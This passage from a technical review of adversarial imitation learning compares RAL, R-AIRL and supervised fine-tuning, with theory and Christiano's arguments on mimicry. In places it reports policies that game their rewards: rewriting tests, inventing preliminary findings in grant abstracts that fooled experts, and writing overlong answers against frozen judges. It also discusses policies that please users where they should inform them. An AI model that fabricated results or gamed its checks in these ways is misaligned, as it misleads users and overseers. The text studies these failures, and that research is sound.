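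With one reward at the end of each trace, R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8 percent with R-AIRL and 70.1 percent with SFT. Rewarding every token was less stable, and the same model's score fell to 38.4 percent. Training with a reward from an external verifier beat R-AIRL in all nine combinations.

Much of R-AIRL's success depends on checking answers against the expert's. Without this check, a 3B model scored 31 percent on GSM8K instead of 56. For questions with short answers, the check is close to what a verifier does, so R-AIRL is only loosely verifier-free.

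The token rewards are more distinctive as a way to locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. For the best model, the drop was within one token of the error in 65.8 percent of cases, compared with 12.1 percent by chance. But the critic had trained on the same kinds of errors, so the test doesn't show how well it would find unfamiliar ones. The policy doesn't benefit from this precision, because R-AIRL averages the token rewards and gives every token in a trace the same score.

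### RAL's separate judge

RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning), by Bou and colleagues, reverses several of RARO's choices. Its judge is a separate model that can be much larger than the policy. Given a question and one answer, the judge outputs a single token without reasoning first, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. D is the probability of A, and the policy's reward is D itself, as in VARL but without the verifier. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of 0 and isn't passed to the judge, which also keeps reasoning from leaking into the judge's input.

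The judge trains with the ordinary classification loss, so its ideal output is u/(1 + u). This output varies with how far the ratio u is from 1, unlike the label that RARO's critic gives, so the reward can shrink smoothly towards ½ as the policy approaches the expert.

Like VARL, RAL pauses the judge's training when the judge becomes too accurate. Its update gate skips the judge's updates while a moving average of the judge's accuracy is above 90 percent for multiplication or 75 percent for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skipped updates in a row, RAL updates the judge anyway.

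For the hardest task, Bou and colleagues also kept two copies of the judge. One trains on the classification task, and the other supplies the rewards. After each update, the reward copy moves a fraction τ of the way towards the training copy:

reward copy ← (1 − τ) · reward copy + τ · training copy

With their setting of τ = 0.005, half of any change in the judge reaches the rewards after about 138 updates. The policy therefore trains against a slow-moving average of recent judges, which smooths out sudden changes.

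### Accuracy on three tasks with a hidden verifier

Bou and colleagues first chose tasks that a program can check and used the program only to measure results. The policies were Qwen3 models. A 0.6B model multiplied four-digit numbers, a 1.7B model solved Countdown-Code, and an 8B model worked out chemical formulae from SMILES strings, which represent molecules as lines of text.

| Method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulae |
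|---|---|---|---|
| RAL, judge the size of the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest judge | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |
| RLVR | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge multiplied by verifier | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| SFT | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |

(The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, with 0.2 for a wrong answer in the right format. If every answer had the right format, the policies solved about 85 percent of the problems with RAL's largest judge, 82 percent with RLVR and 31 percent with SFT.)

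On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL matched RLVR. Its small leads are within the margin of error, and it trained for longer. That is still a strong result for a policy whose reward came only from a judge, though the judge's prompt helped somewhat by describing the multiplication references as exact products and listing the rules of Countdown.

The policy rarely cheated on Countdown-Code by rewriting the test. The design made such cheating unlikely, because the judge's input included a note on whether the answer had changed the test file, and none of the reference solutions had changed it.

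In multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell almost to 50 percent. We would expect this from a successful policy, since even a perfect judge can only spot the wrong answers. When 95 percent of the policy's answers are right, the judge's best possible accuracy is about 52.5 percent.

On chemical formulae, RAL clearly beat RLVR. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge's graded scores helped. When all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong, a verifier gives each of them 0 and the policy learns nothing, but a judge can still give a higher score to a formula that is one hydrogen atom off than to one that is ten off. Consistent with this, they found that more groups produced a learning signal under RAL than under RLVR.

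The row for the reward that multiplies judge and verifier casts some doubt on how much of RAL's lead this explains. All correct answers for a molecule give the same formula, so they should get the same D, and GRPO's normalisation removes the reward's scale. This reward should therefore train the policy just as the verifier alone does, yet it scored 0.776 against the verifier's 0.679. If equivalent rewards can end up about ten points apart, some of RAL's lead may also come from variation between runs, or from details such as the order in which the policy writes the elements.

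### Why SFT wins on chemical formulae

The SFT models learned to answer immediately, and Bou and colleagues tested them with reasoning turned off. Their score of 0.005 on multiplication therefore mostly reflects how poorly a small model multiplies without writing out the steps. RAL's policy could use up to 2,048 tokens, so part of its lead over SFT on the first two tasks comes from being able to reason, but the experiments don't show how much.

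A molecular formula is a count of the atoms in the string, plus the hydrogens the notation leaves out. Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less for this task, and the SFT score of 0.945 supports this. If the policy can produce the answer directly, SFT has an advantage over training on any reward, because each example contains the right answer. Under RAL, the policy has to sample a good answer before it can learn from it, and writing out a long count gives it more chances to make a mistake.

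Which method does better more likely depends on whether the policy can compute the answer without intermediate steps. It can't depend on having a single right answer, since multiplication questions also have exactly one. The comparison is confounded, however, because the chemistry policy was more than ten times the size of the multiplication policy.

### The effect of judge size

Larger judges helped on all three tasks, with the policy and its settings unchanged. On multiplication, even the 0.6B judge brought the policy to about 86 percent, and policies trained with the 1.7B and 4B judges matched RLVR after about 3,000 steps. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with the smaller judges stopped improving or got worse. The policy trained with the 14B judge came close to RLVR, and the one trained with the 32B judge passed it after 4,000 steps.

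The larger judges' scores also tracked the size of an answer's error more closely. This supports the explanation that a better judge supplies a better reward rather than just rejecting more answers. The 32B judge was almost 19 times the size of the policy it trained, so it adds considerable compute to training, but it isn't needed afterwards. GAD's larger discriminator had lowered its policy's scores, but GAD had no gate to hold back a discriminator that was too accurate.

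### A fixed judge and 125 abstracts about oysters

In the next experiment, Bou and colleagues asked an 8B policy to write a plausible research abstract, a task with no right answer. The prompt did not name a field, and all 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical, so the policy could learn the field only from its reward.

In a comparison with RAL, a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw a real abstract next to the policy's and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The policy earned a reward of 1 whenever Haiku mistook its abstract for the real one. Its reward rose steadily, but after 2,000 steps 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, though the wording differed each time. A separate classifier, instructed to exclude environmental toxicology, counted few of them as biomedical.

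With a 14B judge that kept training, almost all the abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity fell, then returned to about its starting level.

The density ratio explains how a judge that reads one abstract at a time can discourage repetition. If 98 percent of the policy's abstracts are about oysters and only 0.1 percent of the real ones are, the real-to-policy ratio for an oyster abstract is about 0.001, and an up-to-date judge gives it almost no reward. A fixed judge gives it the same reward however often the policy repeats it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the judge, because Haiku had never trained on the references. But GAD and the experiments of Wiliński and colleagues showed the same contrast between fixed and updated judges, using discriminators that had trained on references.

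### Grant abstracts that experts took for real

The largest experiment used grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A policy with 32 billion parameters had to write each proposal's abstract from its title alone, and the judge had 235 billion parameters. The references were about 20,000 real abstracts from the 2026 fiscal year.

Bou and colleagues tested the result by showing evaluators a title with two abstracts, one real and one generated, and asking which was generated. The table shows how often the evaluators chose wrongly. An error rate of 50 percent means they did no better than guessing.

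| Author of the generated abstract | Human experts | Five AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Same model before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The human experts all had a doctorate in a biomedical field or were working towards one. Their result for RAL has a margin of 9 points either way, so it is consistent with guessing. The experts were already close to guessing before RAL training, so the AI judges' results are better evidence that RAL changed something. An SFT version of the policy fooled the AI judges only 4 percent of the time.

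The generated abstracts did not fully match the real ones, since the AI judges still chose correctly in about 65 percent of cases. In a test with pairs, no judge can be right more often than ½ plus the total variation, so the average total variation between real and generated abstracts must have been at least about 0.15. The experts' failure to find a difference therefore doesn't show that there was none.

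Grant abstracts usually report preliminary findings, but the policy had no laboratory or data. Bou and colleagues note that later in training the policy increasingly based its hypotheses on such findings. One abstract describes a nanomedicine for acute kidney injury and reports made-up results in which it outperformed the most advanced drug candidate in mice. The real proposal with that title is about a different treatment, particles of tellurium and caffeic acid. Another abstract reports the discovery that the protein Zfp335 keeps young blood stem cells working, but the real proposal never mentions that protein. Both generated abstracts fooled all five AI judges and most of the human experts.

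The judge couldn't have prevented this, because it was given only a title and an abstract, which don't show whether an experiment took place. The same sentence can be true in one proposal and false in another. The game even rewards the policy for inventing findings. Suppose 80 percent of real abstracts report preliminary findings and only 20 percent of the policy's do. An ideal judge that uses only this difference gives an abstract with findings a score of 0.8 and an honest abstract without them a score of 0.2.

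Even a policy that exactly matched the distribution of real abstracts for each title would invent findings. A scientist's abstract depends on the laboratory's results as well as the title, but the policy is given only the title. It would report the kinds of findings that such laboratories tend to have, in the right proportions, without any results to support them. SFT on the same pairs also teaches a model to state findings it can't infer from the title, but RAL made the invented findings much harder to detect.

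In multiplication, by contrast, a policy that matched the references would always be correct, because the references are never wrong and the question contains everything needed to work out the answer. Bou and colleagues propose giving the grant policy real results to write about and showing the judge the same results, so that an invented finding would conflict with something the judge can read.

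## When the game can beat supervised fine-tuning, and what matching an expert leaves out

With unlimited demonstrations, exact optimisation and a network that can represent the expert's distribution, SFT and every version of the game reach the same policy. Any advantage of the game must therefore come from too few demonstrations, a policy class that doesn't contain the expert, or imperfect optimisation. Theorists have concentrated on the first two. Zeng and colleagues point out that the guarantees for cloning assume training finds an exact minimum of the SFT loss, which isn't ensured for neural networks. They add that nobody has worked out what happens when training doesn't reach that minimum.

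### Compounding errors

The best-known argument against SFT is that its errors compound. SFT trains only on the expert's prefixes, so one mistake makes others more likely. Suppose a task gives one point for every step on the expert's path, and the policy has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of leaving the path for good. On average it loses 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss from cloning can grow this fast.

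Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It reduces the problem by asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. How much this helps depends on how much loss a single wrong action adds if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When it adds little, the total loss grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

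The argument is weaker for text than people often suggest, because a reader usually judges the whole response, so a bad response loses one point however long it is. Doubling the length from 100 to 200 tokens would roughly double the share of responses that the policy above spoils, from 9.5 to 18.1 percent, rather than quadruple it.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that learning to recover from mistakes is also less useful when a language model can't take back a token. This applies less to models that reason before answering, since they can try again. And DAgger's guarantee relies on the expert's corrections, which the adversarial game doesn't have. Its discriminator can signal that a response went wrong but can't supply what the expert would have written next.

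### SFT when the policy class contains the expert

The quadratic bound also assumes a learner that counts wrong actions, whereas SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that this difference removes the penalty for length. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a class of |Π| policies, and the total reward of a response lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, a policy trained by SFT on N demonstrations falls short of the expert's average reward by at most

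8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

The response length doesn't appear. It could enter through |Π| if the policy had separate parameters for each position, but language models use the same weights at every position.

The proof compares the expert and the policy from the same starting point. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, and the expert's trajectories are enough to estimate that chance. If the expert varies its responses, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N, but it still doesn't depend on length when R is fixed.

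The bound is much too loose to predict how many demonstrations a real model needs. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. For a network that size, the formula gives a useful guarantee only after more than 600 billion demonstrations. The theorem is better evidence about the effect of length than about how much data is needed.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training copies of neural network experts. The copy's shortfall didn't increase with episode length in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but it did in a text task that involved closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute the increase to the expert, which has to be more complex for longer sequences, and the size of its weights supports that explanation.

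They also proved that no algorithm can beat SFT's rate on every policy class in this setting, even if it can query the expert during training. The adversarial game has less access to the expert, so it can't beat SFT on every class either, though it could on particular ones. In one of their constructions, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but the second action can correct any first one. DAgger learns the correction from a few queries, while a learner with only stored demonstrations needs a great many demonstrations. That advantage again depends on having an expert to query.

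### When the policy can't match the expert

The assumption that the class contains the expert often fails, for instance when a small model imitates a much larger one, as in GAD. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how far the trained policy can then be from the best one available. They measure mismatch by the squared Hellinger distance between whole responses and look for the smallest factor C in

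distance of trained policy ≤ C · distance of best policy + an error that vanishes with more data

For SFT, C grows at least in proportion to response length. It can be infinite if some policies give zero probability to things the expert does.

An invented example shows how response length causes the problem. Suppose 1 percent of the expert's responses are in an unusual style. Policy A matches the expert on the other 99 percent but gives each token of an unusual response a twentieth of the probability the expert gives it. Policy B writes nonsense 99 percent of the time and matches the expert in both styles the other 1 percent of the time.

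| Policy | Forward KL, 100 tokens | Forward KL, 200 tokens | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.01 |
| B | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

At 200 tokens, SFT ranks the policy that nearly always writes nonsense above A, because the penalty for the rare style grows with every token. Reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon rank A higher at both lengths. A real model can represent many policies between these two, so SFT would seldom produce one this bad.

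Rohatgi and colleagues show that a min-max method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, keeps C constant whatever the length. It pits each policy π against a rival π′ from the same class, and each demonstration adds to the rival's score

(√v − 1) / (√v + 1), where v = π′(y|x) / π(y|x)

This value lies between −1 and 1, so one badly predicted response can't outweigh all the others. In the example, it averages about −0.80 when B is the rival to A and +0.80 when A is the rival to B, so the method chooses A.

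The ρ-estimator works entirely from demonstrations, whereas the adversarial game also samples from the policy. But an ideal version of the game, which finds the policy with the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence, has the same strength. By standard inequalities, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at least a quarter of the squared Hellinger distance and at most ln 2 times it. That policy's squared Hellinger distance is therefore at most 4 ln 2 (about 2.8) times the best policy's, at any length. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect the game to beat SFT.

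The game's guarantee depends on an ideal discriminator and exact optimisation. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a common cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm that learns from demonstrations can guarantee a constant C, even for a simple class of models. The game learns from demonstrations, so in the worst cases an efficient version must fail to fully optimise either the discriminator or the policy. The proof doesn't rule out a C that grows more slowly than the length, such as its square root, and it doesn't cover learners that can read the expert's probabilities.

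*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also attributes the benefit of on-policy training to experts outside the policy class, rather than to length alone. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that on-policy training can also help because experts make mistakes, especially in long chains of reasoning. They prove a sharp separation between learning from a noisy expert's stored responses and on-policy distillation, where the expert gives feedback on the policy's own responses. Their version of on-policy distillation also beat SFT in experiments with noisy experts. These results support the adversarial game only indirectly, because its discriminator doesn't use expert feedback on the policy's responses.

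### When checking is easier than writing

The game has no more information about the expert than SFT does, because both use the same demonstrations and the policy's own samples add none. It is therefore puzzling that the game can do better. Swamy and colleagues studied the same puzzle in training on preferences. They prove that if the reward model and the policy come from equivalent classes and training is exact, fitting a reward and then maximising it with an entropy bonus gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly.

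The longer route still worked better in their experiments. They used DPO to train Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, with offline and online versions that started from the same SFT model. The offline version trained on the original preference pairs. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model fitted to those same pairs, and trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether the training set was large or small.

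Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A simple reward can be learned from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. They tested this by removing the difference in difficulty in two ways. With two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, the online gain shrank to at most about 1 point. With a reward that counted words shared with a reference summary, the gain vanished. If the explanation is right, the gap should also close once there is enough data to learn the policy directly. They tested only summarisation, and they describe this explanation as the one they failed to refute.

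It applies less neatly to imitation. The ideal discriminator learns the log of the density ratio, ln P − ln π, which is no simpler than the expert's distribution P. With one demonstration per prompt, a discriminator that memorises the expert's responses resembles the word-overlap reward, since both need the reference text to score a response. The game should therefore help most when a fairly simple discriminator can capture the important differences, such as whether an answer is correct. RAL's success on multiplication and Countdown is consistent with this, but its policy could also reason before answering, while the SFT model couldn't.

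Swamy and colleagues also compared two kinds of reward model, which is relevant to choosing between SPIN and a separate discriminator. One kind gives a single score to a whole response, and the other computes its reward from a policy's token probabilities, as SPIN does. The token-based models were less accurate on held-out preferences and worse at picking the best of many samples. A learner that expresses its reward through a policy still has to learn the policy, which is the harder problem.

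### What a perfect imitator would be

If the game succeeds completely, nobody can tell the policy's responses from the expert's, so the policy makes the expert's mistakes as often as the expert does. The guarantees from Foster and colleagues compare the policy with the expert, and they hold even if the expert is bad.

If many people wrote the demonstrations, the policy learns to imitate the mixture of their answers. Suppose four in five of them would answer a medical question correctly. A perfect imitator would be right four times in five, and might contradict itself when asked again. Taking the most common of many samples would nearly always give the right answer, but the game discourages the policy from always giving that answer itself, because its answers would then be easy to distinguish from the group's.

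Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discusses this ceiling in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, which concerns a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng. In that method, a precursor of GAIL, a linear classifier separates the expert from the learner. Christiano notes that the learner can never outperform the expert and will copy every quirk the classifier can measure. But he doubts that this limits imitation to human ability, because the demonstrators can use AI systems. A policy that imitates a person working with an AI assistant could do more than any unaided person.

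A perfect match is also weak evidence of how a policy will handle unfamiliar prompts. The divergences average over the training prompts, so if one prompt in a million is of some unusual kind, a policy could answer all such prompts disastrously and add at most 0.000001 to the average total variation. The discriminator can't help with prompts that have no demonstrations. Even on familiar prompts, a policy may lack the information the expert used, as with the invented findings in RAL's grant abstracts.

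Matching the expert's behaviour also doesn't determine what the policy aims at, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. A policy that tries to inform its users and one that tries to please them could give identical responses to every training prompt, and the discriminator would then score them the same. They would differ only on prompts where informing and pleasing require different answers, and the demonstrations may not include any.

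### Christiano's case against mimicry

When a policy can't match the expert, the closest imitation can be one the expert doesn't want. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to succeed, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. Its best imitation is therefore to fail every time, even though the person wants it to succeed slowly, which never happens in the demonstrations.

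The divergences bear this out:

| Robot's behaviour | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.00 | 0.593 | 0.95 |
| Succeeds slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | infinite | 0.658 | 0.95 |

Total variation is the only divergence here that doesn't favour failure over slow success. Forward KL is infinite in both rows because the robot never succeeds quickly, but the part of it that training can change is lower when the robot fails. In the game, slow success has a density ratio of 0 and failure has a positive ratio, so an ideal discriminator gives failure the higher reward.

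The same can happen with text. An expert who knows the answer never writes "I don't know". A weaker policy that can't work out the answer would serve the user best by writing that, but an ideal discriminator would detect it at once, while a confident wrong answer in the expert's style is harder to detect.

Christiano gives another example from video games. If the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't, the classifier may rely on that one difference to tell them apart. The learner then keeps trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways.

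His remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is to let the expert adapt too. The game has three players: Hugh, the human; Arthur, the AI system being trained; and Eva, who tries to tell them apart. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur. In the block example, Hugh would start stacking slowly, and Arthur could then copy him. In the video game, Hugh would stop collecting stars.

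Arthur can learn a task this way if he and Hugh can both do it in ways Eva can't tell apart. This may rule out some tasks that each can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur doesn't learn to move at all. The scheme also needs an expert who is available during training and can understand what distinguishes his behavior from Arthur's, whereas the language-model systems above mostly work from stored responses. Christiano suggests that researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks and methods that their systems can imitate.

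### Changing the comparison or adding a verifier

Trainers can also change the discriminator's input. If it is given only whether the blocks end up stacked, it can't distinguish slow success from fast success, and the best imitation is to succeed 95 percent of the time. VARL's feature map works on this principle, and richer features can preserve more of what people care about. But someone has to decide that speed doesn't matter, and on tasks where speed does matter, leaving it out would hide a failing.

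A verifier that checks for a finished stack also helps, but multiplying its reward by the discriminator's isn't always enough. If the discriminator's input includes the time taken, an ideal discriminator gives slow success a score of 0, so the product is 0 for both slow success and failure. Adding the two rewards instead gives slow success 1 and failure less than 1. Multiplication works if the discriminator's input includes only the outcome, because every success then earns the same reward and every failure earns 0. The robot can then improve on the person by never failing.

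Christiano considers maximising some measure of success a sensible response, and the only one that researchers understand well. He would still like to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has its own dangers.

### Imitation as a cautious default

The case for imitation, as Christiano puts it, is that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". It wouldn't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. In the three-player game, Arthur is rewarded only for fooling Eva, not for his effects on the outside world. Hugh would hardly ever take a catastrophic action, so if Eva can recognise one, she will attribute it to Arthur, which gives him a reason to avoid it.

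Christiano adds that this assurance fails when the match is imperfect, and how badly it fails depends on the divergence. If the expert gives a harmful response one time in a million, a policy with a reverse KL of 0.1 from policy to expert can give that response at most 1.2 percent of the time. A forward KL of 0.1 allows up to 9.5 percent, and a total variation of 0.1 allows up to 10 percent. Reverse KL sets the lowest limit of the three at this level, but 1.2 percent is still about 12,000 times the expert's rate.

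Adversarial imitation is also less cautious during training than at the game's saddle point. Each policy step maximises a learned score, and the policy can raise that score by doing things the expert never did. In GAD and in the experiments of Wiliński and colleagues, for example, policies trained against frozen discriminators produced overlong answers. The method's caution therefore depends on updating the discriminator as the policy changes.
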